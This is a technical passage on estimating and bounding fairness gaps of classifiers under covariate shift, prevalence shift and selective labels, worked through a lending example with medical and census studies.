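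The evidence that MutPred2 treats ancestry groups similarly comes from two studies that used different methods, but they are not independent of each other or of the program, because Predrag Radivojac co-wrote both and helped develop MutPred2. Equal accuracy per variant also would not mean equal results for patients. Hoffing and colleagues found that people of African ancestry carried an average of 34.9 rare variants that the tools could not classify as harmful or benign, compared with 22.3 for the group with the fewest.

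Laboratory experiments that measure how variants affect a protein could provide a better test, because their results do not depend on which patients doctors have tested. Researchers could run them on a random sample of gnomAD variants from each ancestry group and compare the program's error rates directly, without weights. The experiments would not always show whether a variant causes disease, because a variant can alter a protein without doing so.

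## Using predicted outcomes alongside weights

A lender can also predict each new applicant's chance of repaying and average the predictions, instead of reweighting old outcomes. Both methods assume covariate shift, but reweighting needs a model of how the applicants have changed, while prediction needs a model of who repays. The lender can combine the two methods so that the estimate is right if either model is.

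### An expected confusion matrix

Let m(x) be the predicted chance that an applicant with features x will repay. An accepted applicant then counts as m(x) of a true positive and 1 − m(x) of a false positive. A rejected one counts as m(x) of a false negative and 1 − m(x) of a true negative. Adding up these fractions over a group's new records gives its expected confusion matrix, from which

TPR(a) ≈ Σ m·Ŷ / Σ m

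FPR(a) ≈ Σ (1 − m)·Ŷ / Σ (1 − m)

with all sums over new records in group a. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses the same sums to evaluate a classifier of objects in the sky without knowing their true types.

In the lending example, the predicted chance is 0.8 for a high score and 0.2 for a low one. The expected counts per 1,000 new applicants are:

| Group | Accepted, repay | Accepted, default | Rejected, repay | Rejected, default | True positive rate | False positive rate |
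|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b | 160 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 0.5 | 0.059 |

These rates exactly match those from weighting because each prediction is the old repayment rate at that score. The match is not evidence that covariate shift holds, since both methods assume it.

### Recalibrating scores for the new population

Many classifiers already produce a score between 0 and 1 that could serve as the prediction. The score must be calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have a positive outcome. Scores that are calibrated in the training population can be miscalibrated in deployment, even under covariate shift, because people with the same score can have different features.

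Suppose a model gives a score of 0.5 to both salaried applicants, 70% of whom repay, and self-employed applicants, 30% of whom repay. If the old data contains equal numbers of each, half of them repay and the score is calibrated. If 80% of the new applicants with this score are self-employed, 38% will repay.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, use density-ratio weights to correct the scores:

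1. Estimate a weight for each old record with a classifier that separates old records from new ones.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the old outcomes from the score alone, using the weights.
3. Apply the regression to the new records' scores.
4. Use the results to fill in the expected confusion matrix.

In the example, salaried applicants get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and self-employed applicants get 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the weighted repayment rate at a score of 0.5 is 38%, which is the correct value. The recalibrated scores do not affect any decisions, so the original classifier does not need to be calibrated and the regression can take any form.

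Another option is to prepare a model for many possible populations in advance. Fairness researchers developed multicalibration to make a model's probabilities correct within many groups, and later extended it to weighting functions. Białek and colleagues prove that if those functions include the true density ratio, the limit on the model's calibration error still holds after the shift. Otherwise, the limit rises by at most the average distance between the true ratio and the closest function. Covering every plausible shift could require a very large set of functions, so Białek and colleagues recalibrate for one new population at a time.

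They also prove that the error in an accuracy estimate is no larger than the average calibration error in the new population. This bound does not apply to the true positive rate, because its denominator is also an estimate. In the lending example, an average calibration error of 0.05 in group b could change the group's estimated true positive rate by up to 0.093.

### Tests on census data

Białek and colleagues tested the method on US census data from 2015 to 2018, using five prediction tasks, including income and employment, in each of the 50 states. They trained five kinds of model on the 2015 data and fitted the estimators on the 2016 data. They then estimated performance on successive chunks of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018 and compared the estimates with the performance calculated from the true outcomes. They excluded small datasets and models that did worse than guessing, which left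 959 combinations of dataset and model, with 36,557 chunks.

The table gives the average error divided by the standard error of each measure in a random sample of 2,000 records. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate into one score. The two confidence methods estimate performance from how far the model's scores are from 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
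| Share of predictions above a confidence threshold | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Change in average confidence | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Calibrated scores without weights | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Weighted old outcomes | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Recalibrated scores | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Two further baselines estimated accuracy less well than assuming no change did, and one of them covered only accuracy. If performance had been stable, assuming no change would still have scored about 0.8, because chance makes measured performance vary between chunks. Recalibration therefore left little avoidable error on average, but it was only modestly better than plain weighting for accuracy and AUC.

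F1 is the most relevant of the three measures for separation because, like the true positive rate, it depends on how many positives the classifier misses. Recalibration reduced the average F1 error by 16% compared with weighting. Calibrated scores without weights also had a slightly lower average F1 error than weighting, but they made more large errors. Their root mean squared error was 2.12, versus 1.74 for weighting and 1.34 for recalibration.

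This ranking may not hold elsewhere. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that averaging a model's confidence often beat more complex estimators on synthetic data with covariate shift. However, the results depended heavily on the case.

Białek and colleagues also tested the methods on eight datasets where the covariate shift assumption may not hold. Recalibration again had the smallest errors, at 1.52 for accuracy, 0.83 for AUC and 0.67 for F1, compared with 1.59, 0.88 and 0.75 for weighting. However, they fitted the estimators partly on labelled records from the shifted populations, which a lender waiting for outcomes would not have.

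Recalibration probably helps because it smooths the outcomes. With plain weighting, a single old record with a weight of 40 adds either 40 or nothing to the count of repayers. A regression instead averages that record's outcome with those of records with similar scores. Białek and colleagues prove that when the population has not changed, averaging calibrated scores never gives a more variable accuracy estimate than averaging outcomes. They assume exact calibration, but in practice the analyst has to learn the calibration from the same old outcomes. In a test on Californian employment data with chunks of 100 to 5,000 records, every method did worse on small chunks, and weighting worsened the most.

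### Running the calculation by group

Białek and colleagues evaluated each chunk as a whole and did not test fairness gaps. In a 2022 workshop poster, *Estimating Fairness in the Absence of Ground-Truth Labels*, Bao, Dai and colleagues ask how well existing performance estimators extend to fairness measures, but they describe their attempts to find the best method as initial.

To estimate a separation gap, an analyst would run all four steps separately for each group, because a shared regression can hide a gap even if nothing has shifted. Suppose two groups are the same size, and half the members of each have high scores. In both groups, 80% of high scorers repay, but only 10% of low scorers repay in group a, compared with 30% in group b. If the lender accepts only high scorers, the true positive rate is 0.889 in group a and 0.727 in group b. A shared regression would predict 20% repayment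 for every low scorer, so the estimated rate would be 0.8 in both groups and the estimated gap would be zero.

Splitting the data also makes the estimates much noisier. If a minority is 10% of a 2,000-record chunk and 20% of its members have positive outcomes, only 40 people determine its true positive rate. If that rate is 0.8, its standard error is about 6 percentage points. If the method's typical error were still about one standard error, as it was for whole chunks, that error would be as large as many of the gaps a fairness check is meant to find.

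### Correcting predictions with weighted residuals

Within a group, the denominator of the true positive rate is the average of Y in deployment. For any prediction m,

E_T[Y] = E_T[m] + E_T[Y − m]

= E_T[m] + E_S[w·(Y − m)]

The first line adds and subtracts m. The second applies the importance-weighting identity to the residual Y − m, which is the actual outcome minus the predicted one. The lender can calculate the first term from new features and the second from old records. Treating the numerator in the same way gives

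numerator = (average of m·Ŷ over new records) + (average of w·Ŷ·(Y − m) over old records)

denominator = (average of m over new records) + (average of w·(Y − m) over old records)

with all records from group a. The ratio is the doubly robust estimator of TPR(a). Steingrimsson and colleagues study this estimator for the sensitivity of medical models. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) develops the equivalent for measures that average a loss over people, such as squared error.

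Suppose a bad model predicts 50% repayment for everyone in group b. The lender accepts 20% of the group's new applicants, so predictions alone give a numerator of 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.10, a denominator of 0.50 and a true positive rate of 0.2, which is the acceptance rate. A model that cannot distinguish repayers from defaulters within a group always gives this result, so the estimated separation gaps equal the independence gap.

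The weighted residuals from the old records correct the error. Among high scorers, 400 repayers each have a residual of +0.5 and 100 defaulters each have −0.5, for a total of 150. Multiplying by their weight of 0.4 and dividing by the 1,000 old records gives 0.06. The low scorers' residuals total −150, and the same calculation with their weight of 1.6 gives −0.24.

| Group b | Numerator | Denominator | True positive rate |
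|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Correction from high scorers | +0.06 | +0.06 | |
| Correction from low scorers | 0 | −0.24 | |
| Combined | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.5 |

The false positive rate follows from the same figures: (0.20 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.059.

The estimator also works if the predictions are right and the weights are wrong. With predictions of 0.8 and 0.2, the residuals at each score add up to zero, so the correction is zero for any weights that depend only on the score.

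If both are wrong, the error in the denominator is, in large samples,

E_S[(ŵ − w) · (m* − m)]

where ŵ is the estimated weight and m* is the true chance of repayment. Multiplying two small errors gives a much smaller one. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0.4 and 1.6, and the predictions are 0.7 and 0.25 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Weighting alone gives a true positive rate of 0.57 and predictions alone give 0.41, but the combined estimate is 0.504. If both errors are large, their product can be large too.

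This property makes it safer to use flexible machine-learning models, whose errors can shrink slowly as the data grow. In Ulichney and Coston's version for average loss, it is enough for each model's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records. The product of the errors then shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate at which sampling error shrinks, so ordinary confidence intervals are valid in large samples. As with the weights, the lender should compute each prediction with a model that did not train on that record. Otherwise the model may fit the records so closely that the residuals are near zero, and the correction based on them has almost no effect.

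"Doubly robust" refers only to errors in the two models. If repayment among low scorers falls, the combined estimate is as wrong as the other estimates. If the old data contain nobody like some of the new applicants, the estimate for those applicants depends on predictions alone, with no residuals to correct the predictions.

Large weights remain a problem. If the model predicts 0.8 for a self-employed applicant with a weight of 40, the applicant adds 8 to the weighted sum of residuals if they repay, but subtracts 32 if they default. Because residuals can be negative, an estimated rate can fall below 0 or rise above 1, which cannot happen with plain weighting.

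### When past decisions determine which outcomes exist

A lender that knows the outcomes of only the applicants it approved must correct for its past approvals as well as for the change in applicants. Ulichney and Coston correct for both. They assume covariate shift, and that among old records with the same features, whether an outcome was recorded is unrelated to the outcome. The simpler correction described earlier also requires this second assumption. Neither assumption is testable from the data. They also assume that every kind of old record has at least some minimum chance of having a recorded outcome, which is partly testable from the data, and that the density ratio has an upper limit.

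Let e(x) be the chance that an old record with features x has a recorded outcome. The doubly robust estimator stays the same, except that each residual gets the weight w(x)/e(x) and records without outcomes contribute zero. Ulichney and Coston derive this for a model's average error, but it also works for the numerator and denominator of the true positive rate.

Suppose, as before, that the lender approved all high scorers and a random quarter of low scorers. Among group b's low scorers, outcomes are now known for only 25 repayers and 100 defaulters. With the 50% model, their residuals add up to −37.5. Applying the weight of 1.6/0.25 = 6.4 gives −240, the same total as when every outcome was known, so the estimated true positive rate is again 0.5. A weight of 1.6 would give a total of −60, a denominator of 0.50 and a rate of 0.32.

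A single ratio would also work here if it compared new applicants directly with the old applicants who have outcomes. The weights would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.8/0.2 = 4, which are in the same proportion as 0.4 and 6.4. Estimating the two corrections separately also shows whether a large weight comes from a change in applicants or from strict past decisions.

In the intensive-care simulations described earlier, Ulichney and Coston made older patients more likely to have the bad outcome and less likely to have it recorded. In the three hospitals with different patients, their estimator's advantage was clearer for bias than for overall error. On overall error, correcting only for the change in patients did about as well in one hospital, and correcting only for missing outcomes did about as well in another. In the third, the intervals were too wide to identify the best method.

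They also used real outcomes from four laboratory measurements, including troponin, a marker of heart damage. These results exist only for patients whose clinicians ordered the test. For low blood oxygen at one hospital, the estimate with no correction for the change in patients was much lower than the doubly robust one. Because untested patients' results are unknown, this comparison shows that the choice of correction matters, but not which estimate is right.

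Testing was probably related to the outcome even among patients with the same recorded features. The model used demographics, admission details and the type of unit, but doctors order a troponin test partly because of symptoms such as chest pain. In simulations where an unrecorded factor affected both testing and outcomes, every estimator became more biased as the factor's influence grew. The doubly robust estimator did much better when the density ratio was unstable, with the least bias and the lowest overall error. Ulichney and Coston suggest using the method to compare groups but do not test it for that purpose.

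Once outcomes for accepted new applicants arrive, a lender may be tempted to predict only the missing ones. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show how errors in those predictions distort the gap:

estimated TPR = true TPR · (1 − r·ε / φ)

Here r is the group's rejection rate, ε is how much the predictions overstate repayment among rejected applicants, and φ is the group's share of repayers after filling in the missing outcomes.

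Suppose the model predicts 10% repayment for rejected applicants in both groups when the true figure is 20%. Group a's estimated true positive rate is then 0.889 instead of 0.8, and group b's is 0.667 instead of 0.5. The estimated gap is 0.22 instead of 0.30. The same prediction error raises group b's estimate more because the lender rejects 80% of group b and only 50% of group a.

### Adding a small labelled sample

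An analyst who can obtain outcomes for a random sample of the deployment population no longer needs to assume covariate shift, but small samples give imprecise estimates of the gaps between groups. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) give an example in which a minority is 20% of the population, 20% of each group has a positive outcome, and the groups' true positive rates are 95% and 90%. Estimating the gap between these rates to within one percentage point with 95% probability takes at least 96,000 labelled records.

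Ji and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed by using the labels they had to calibrate a model's scores separately for each group, then applying the calibrated scores to unlabelled records. A Bayesian model pools information about the shape of the calibration curve across groups, which helps when some groups have very few labels. But the curve has only three parameters per group, and if the true relationship has a different shape, the estimates can be wrong despite being precise.

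Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, demonstrated this problem in a simulation with 400 labelled and about 20,000 unlabelled records. When the assumptions behind Ji and colleagues' method failed, the method substantially underestimated the gap in true positive rates, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, this coverage fell below 40% because the intervals narrowed but the bias remained.

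Gao and Gronsbell instead predict the missing outcomes with a flexible regression for each group, which can use information the original model did not. Each regression includes the classifier's decision as a predictor, so the residuals average almost exactly zero among accepted people and among rejected people. Errors in the regression's form therefore do not bias the estimated true positive rate in large samples. The weighted residuals in the doubly robust estimator serve the same purpose, but in their method every weight is 1 because the labelled and unlabelled records come from the same population.

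In the lending example, a random sample of 400 new applicants from group b would include about 128 repayers. If the lender used only the labels from this sample, its estimate of the group's true positive rate would have a standard error of 0.044. Also using the scores of a large number of unlabelled applicants would reduce the standard error to 0.031, which halves the variance.

Gao and Gronsbell found a similar gain in hospital records. They used 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones to audit a model that identifies depression from discharge summaries. Compared with using the labels alone, their method cut the variance of the estimated gaps in true and false positive rates between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%. Neither gap was statistically significant.

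This approach suits cases like depression, where clinicians can read old notes and label a patient in minutes. A lender would still have to wait for loans to mature and approve some randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject. If it labelled some kinds of applicants more often than others, it would need to weight the labelled records to correct for that.

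## Bounds for shifts that weights cannot correct

A lender that cannot wait for outcomes or label a random sample can still allow for a change in repayment that would not show up in the new records. It decides how much repayment at each score might have changed and reports the resulting range of gaps between groups.

In the lending example, 200 of every 1,000 new applicants from group b have high scores, and 160 of those repay. If a share r of the 800 low scorers repay, the true positive rate is

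TPR(b) = 160 / (160 + 800r)

The old records give r = 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.5 for group b. If r could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, that rate falls from 0.667 to 0.4 as r rises. Group a's rate is 0.8, so the gap grows from 0.133 to 0.4. The false positive gap changes only slightly, from 0.147 to 0.133, because low scorers make up most of group b's defaulters across this range.

The range depends on which repayment rates the lender allows to change:

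| Repayment rates that may have changed | True positive gap |
|---|---|
| None (covariate shift) | 0.300 |
| Low scorers in both groups, by the same amount, up to 10 points | 0.222 to 0.327 |
| Low scorers in group b, by up to 10 points | 0.133 to 0.400 |
| High and low scorers in group b, by up to 10 points each | 0.108 to 0.432 |
| High and low scorers in both groups, by up to 10 points each | 0.008 to 0.532 |
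| Everyone in group b, by any amount | −0.200 to 0.800 |

The second row has a narrower range than the third, even though it covers more applicants, because a change to both groups partly cancels out in the gap between them. The second row would suit a recession that affects low scorers in both groups, and the third the closure of a factory that mostly employs people from group b.

Older loans can help set the limit. If repayment among low scorers never changed by more than 6 points from one yearly cohort to the next, a limit of 10 points leaves some margin, though an unusual year could still exceed it. The range also doesn't account for sampling error, so each end needs its own confidence interval.

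A lender that doesn't want to choose a limit can instead calculate how large a change would reverse its conclusion. Suppose it accepts a gap of up to 0.1. If only group b's low scorers have changed, their repayment rate would have to fall from 20% to below 8.6% for the gap to be acceptable. People who know the local economy can judge whether such a fall is plausible, even if they know nothing about density ratios.

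### How far a gap can move with the population

Chen and colleagues still assume covariate shift or prevalence shift, but they bound how much a fairness gap can grow if each group's distribution moves by no more than a given amount. This bound is useful before launch, when the lender has no new records at all.

For independence, let w be the density ratio within a group. The change in the group's acceptance rate equals the covariance between w and the decision in the old population. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

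new gap ≤ old gap + Σ √( AR(g) · [1 − AR(g)] · Var(w_g) )

where the sum runs over the two groups and AR(g) is the old acceptance rate. In the lending example, group b's weights of 0.4 and 1.6 have a variance of 0.36, and its old acceptance rate is 0.5. The bound is therefore 0 + √(0.25 · 0.36) = 0.30, exactly the true gap. Group a adds nothing because it has not changed.

The bound is exact here only because the weight depends only on the score, which also determines the decision. Suppose half of the applicants at each score were young before the shift, and a quarter are young after it. Age does not affect the decision, so the true gap is still 0.30, but the variance of the weights rises to 0.70 and the bound rises to 0.42. With dozens of features, most of the variation in the weights may be unrelated to the decision.

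Chen and colleagues state this bound for covariate shift, but the derivation doesn't use outcomes, so it holds even if repayment changes. The bound is largest for groups with an acceptance rate near one half. With the same variance of 0.36, an acceptance rate of 0.5 could change by up to 0.30, but a rate of 0.1 could change by at most 0.18.

Bounding separation under covariate shift takes two steps. The analyst finds the lowest and highest true positive rates, l and u, that each group could have after a shift of the allowed size. The gap then cannot exceed the larger of

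u(a) − l(b) and u(b) − l(a)

To find l and u, Chen and colleagues measure the shift within a group by

D = √( Σ p_S(y=1 | x) · [p_T(x) − p_S(x)]² )

This is an ordinary distance between the old and new feature distributions, except that it gives more weight to the kinds of applicants who usually repay. They derive the limits geometrically and concede that the resulting formula is not easy to interpret.

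In the lending example, D can be found without the geometry. The two repayment rates, 0.8 and 0.2, add up to 1, so D is the change in the share of high scores. Group b's share fell from 0.5 to 0.2, so D = 0.3. A shift of up to 0.3 could leave the share anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and the true positive rate anywhere from 0.5 to 0.941. If group a's true positive rate stays at 0.8, the gap is at most 0.30, which is again the true value. If both groups may shift by up to 0.3, the bound is 0.441.

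Under prevalence shift the separation gap does not change, so only independence needs a bound. If group g's prevalence changes by at most B(g),

new gap ≤ old gap + Σ B(g) · |TPR(g) − FPR(g)|

If the share of people who repay falls by 30 points in group b and stays the same in group a, the bound is 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18, which equals the increase found earlier. If the share falls by 30 points in both groups, the bound is 0.36 even though the true gap is still zero, because the formula doesn't account for the direction of each change. The bound also grows with the difference between the true and false positive rates, so the guarantee is weaker for a more accurate classifier.

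Chen and colleagues compared the bounds with real changes in 1,599,229 US census records from 2014 to 2018. Their classifiers predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, with a separate classification cutoff for each sex. To decide which bound to use, they scored how much each variable differed between populations. Between states, race scored 0.255 and income 0.0001, so they used the covariate shift bounds. Between 2014 and 2018 within a state, income scored 0.1 and every feature scored less than 0.01, so they used the prevalence shift bound. This comparison needs incomes from both populations, so a lender without new outcomes could not repeat it.

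For moves between states, the independence bound was useful only for some cutoffs. The separation bound was correctly above the true gap, and was tightest for the more accurate classifiers. For changes over time, the independence bound was too high but of the right order of magnitude. That is a good result given that neither assumption held exactly, but it may not be enough for a decision. For example, if a gap will grow by 0.02, a bound of 0.10 is roughly the right size but could still lead a lender to abandon an acceptable classifier.

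These bounds also do not cover a shift that breaks both assumptions. Chen and colleagues note that when covariate shift and prevalence shift happen together, an analyst cannot apply one bound after the other without information about the population between the two shifts.

### The worst case within a chosen distance

An audit can also drop both assumptions and consider every population close to the old one. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that records must move to turn one population into the other. Another version takes the square root of the average squared distance, which penalises long moves more heavily. A classifier is certified at level ε if its fairness gap is at most ε in every population within a chosen radius of the data.

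The distance measures changes in features and is infinite if any record must change group or outcome. Every population within the radius therefore has the same share of each combination of group and outcome as the old data. For example, the features of group b's repayers may change, but their share of the population may not.

To find the worst case, the audit moves records across the classifier's decision boundary to widen the gap, starting with those that widen it most per unit of distance moved. Suppose the lender has 2,000 old records, 500 of them repayers from group b, and a high score and a low score are a distance of 1 apart. A radius of 0.01 allows 20 records to move. If 20 of group b's accepted repayers drop to a low score, the group's true positive rate falls from 0.80 to 0.76, and the gap grows from 0 to 0.04. A radius of 0.05 allows a gap of 0.20, and a radius of 0.10 allows 0.40.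 With a tolerance of 0.1, the classifier passes only if the radius is at most 0.025.

The result is also worse for small groups. If only 100 of the 2,000 records were repayers from group b, moving 20 of them would change the rate by 0.20 instead of 0.04. The scale of the features also matters because a radius of 0.01 allows different populations when income is in dollars than when it is in thousands of dollars.

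Part of the radius accounts for sampling error. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, for a large enough sample, the worst-case gap around the sample is very likely to be at least as large as the true gap in the population the sample came from. For this to hold, the radius must exceed α/√N, where N is the number of records and α depends on the model and the required confidence. To protect against a real shift of size δ as well, the analyst uses a radius of δ + α/√N. More data from before the shift reduces the second term but cannot determine δ.

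The experiments mostly concern sampling error. Ehyaei and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 records from eight datasets and measured fairness gaps on each sample. The gaps varied widely, even when the classifier stayed the same. They then trained 10,000 classifiers on samples of 1,000 applications for home equity credit and computed each classifier's worst-case fairness gap at a radius of 0.01, which was usually above the gap in the full dataset. Because the samples came from that same dataset, this shows that the certificate protects against an unlucky sample, but not that a radius of 0.01 would cover a change in applicants.

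No radius includes the shift in the lending example, because the distance does not allow for a change in a group's share of repayers. When group b's share of high scores falls to 20%, its share of repayers falls from 50% to 32%. For separation, the lender can ignore that change and compare only the features of people with a given group and outcome. Measured this way, the shift has a size of 0.11. At that radius, the worst-case gap in true positive rates is 0.44, while the actual gap is 0.30. However, the lender would need the new outcomes to know that the radius should be 0.11. This method does not work for independence, because acceptance rates depend on the share of repayers.

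### When the causes of selection are only partly known

Medical researchers often know something about how a hospital's patients differ from the wider population, but not everything. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, use that partial knowledge to bound a model's average loss, a measure of its prediction error. They divide the causes of selection into variables u, such as age and income, whose joint distribution in the wider population is known, and variables v, such as disability, for which only averages and variances are known. The bound is

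loss in deployment ≤ E_S[w(u) · φ · loss]

φ = [largest value of p_S(x, y | u, v) over all v] / p_S(x, y | u)

The weight w(u) is the usual density ratio for the known variables. The factor φ sets the frequency of each combination of features and outcome to its highest value across the categories of v.

Suppose that among patients of a certain age, a model misses the disease in 2% of those without a disability and raises a false alarm in 8%. Among disabled patients, it misses the disease in 25% and raises a false alarm in 5%. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the bound adds the higher rate for each kind of error, giving 25% + 8% = 33%. This bound holds for any share of disabled patients, but it is higher than any mix of the two groups could produce, since their total error rates are 10% and 30%.

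Liu and colleagues tested the bound on 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US health research programme, by simulating selection into a biased sample. The bound was valid (at or above the true loss, within a small tolerance) in 97% of cases, compared with 82% for the best alternative, which weighted by the known variables alone. The bound exceeded the true loss by 0.06 on average, measured in log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, and by more than about 0.17 in 5% of cases. They had searched for prediction tasks where selection clearly hurt the model, and a method that underestimates the damage is especially likely to fail on such tasks.

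A more realistic test used records from one Boston hospital as the biased sample and All of Us as the wider population. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, where the true loss was known, the bound was close to it and much better than the alternatives.

The method still assumes that selection depends only on u and v, and that patients with the same values of both are alike inside and outside the sample. It also relies on a guess, based on the known averages, about which variables belong in v. If a sample is too small to contain some kinds of patient, the bound can fall below the true loss.

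This bound applies to average loss, not to a fairness gap. To bound a gap, an analyst could get a lower bound by taking the minimum over v instead of the maximum, then subtract one group's lower bound from the other's upper bound. The slack in the two bounds would add up, so if each were off by 0.05, the bound on the gap would be off by 0.10. Bounding a gap in true positive rates would also require limits on how many people in each group have the disease. Liu and colleagues did not test either extension.

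### Guarantees when the population's composition changes

Unlike a change in group sizes, a change in the mix of people within a group can alter the gap between the groups. In an earlier example, the lender accepted 90% of group b's repayers who were established residents and 40% of those who were newcomers. If newcomers could make up anywhere from 20% to 60% of group b's repayers, the group's true positive rate could be anywhere from 0.8 down to 0.6, and its gap with group a anywhere from 0 to 0.2. These ranges assume nothing about the newcomers' share beyond the two limits, but they require newcomers and established residents each to resemble those in the old records.

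Shifty, a family of training algorithms, uses this kind of reasoning to provide a fairness guarantee. The user gives an interval for the share of each demographic category in deployment. The algorithm aims to return a classifier only if, with high confidence, it meets the chosen fairness limit for every composition within those intervals. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the original experiments and found that the guarantee was reliable. They could not confirm the original claim that, with enough training data, the guarantee does not reduce accuracy.

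*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* adds a guarantee about the overall acceptance rate. With two groups, that rate is a straight line in group b's share of applicants:

overall rate = AR(a) + share of b · [AR(b) − AR(a)]

In the lending example, the overall acceptance rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as group b's share goes from 0 to 1, and this drop of 0.3 is the independence gap. A classifier therefore satisfies independence exactly when its overall acceptance rate does not depend on the groups' shares. Similarly, if only the groups' shares among repayers change, the overall true positive rate stays constant exactly when the groups have equal true positive rates.

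The paper's training method keeps the overall rate near a chosen target t across a range of group shares, which limits both the gap and the drift. Suppose the user weights all shares from 10% to 90% equally, and training holds the typical distance from t to 0.02. In large samples, the theorem then limits the independence gap to 0.087 and the overall rate's distance from t to 0.055 at any share in that range. A lender with a fixed budget might value the limit on the overall rate, because the number of people it lends to would not change much if the mix of its applicants changed.

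In a test on census data, classifiers trained in California made predictions for 11 other states with different racial compositions. The new method's acceptance rate stayed closest to the target in all 11. The rate still varied somewhat between states, which the paper attributes to differences beyond the groups' shares. The guarantee assumes that features and outcomes within each group stay the same, so it covers neither the change in scores nor the change in repayment in the lending example.

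### Ranges that settle the question and ranges that do not

Whether a range is useful depends on the decision it has to inform. With a tolerance of 0.1, the lender can conclude that the gap is too large under every change in the first four rows of the table at the start of this section, because the smallest gap in those rows is 0.108. In the fifth row, the gap could be as small as 0.008 or as large as 0.532, so it may be within the tolerance. The lender can report that the gap is unacceptable if repayment at each score has changed by up to 10 points in group b alone, but that the records are not enough to decide whether it is acceptable if both groups may have changed independently. That is more informative than the single estimate of 0.30 or the widest range.

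Ranges for real data may often be too wide to be useful. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 standard fairness datasets for three problems: outcomes that are a poor stand-in for what matters, records that cover only a selected part of the population, and outcomes that depend on the organisation's other decisions, such as the interest rate on a loan. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. For each problem, the analyst draws a causal graph, sets a limit on the problem's size and computes the lowest and highest fairness gaps compatible with the data. Realistic problems could make these ranges too wide to be informative. Independence was the most robust measure, while measures that compare the accuracy of positive or negative predictions were the most fragile.

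Their method uses only the group, the outcome and the decision, so some of that width comes from ignoring features. Liu and colleagues similarly criticize methods that assume little about selection, because users have to set the limits ad hoc and can get very loose bounds. But a tighter limit chosen only to get a clear answer would be no better than assuming covariate shift.

Outside information can narrow a range without that problem. Suppose the repayment rates at both scores in group b may have changed by up to 10 percentage points. The gap then lies between 0.108 and 0.432. If a credit bureau reports that 24% of the group's new applicants will repay, most combinations of the two rates become impossible, and the gap must lie between 0.133 and 0.217.

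A few well-chosen outcomes can narrow the bounds even more than an overall figure, because they replace an assumed limit with a measured one. In the simplest version of the example, all the uncertainty comes from group b's low scorers. If the lender approved 400 of them at random and waited for the results, it would know their repayment rate to within about 4 points, and the gap would lie between about 0.24 and 0.35. However, at the old repayment rate, about 320 of those 400 loans would default.
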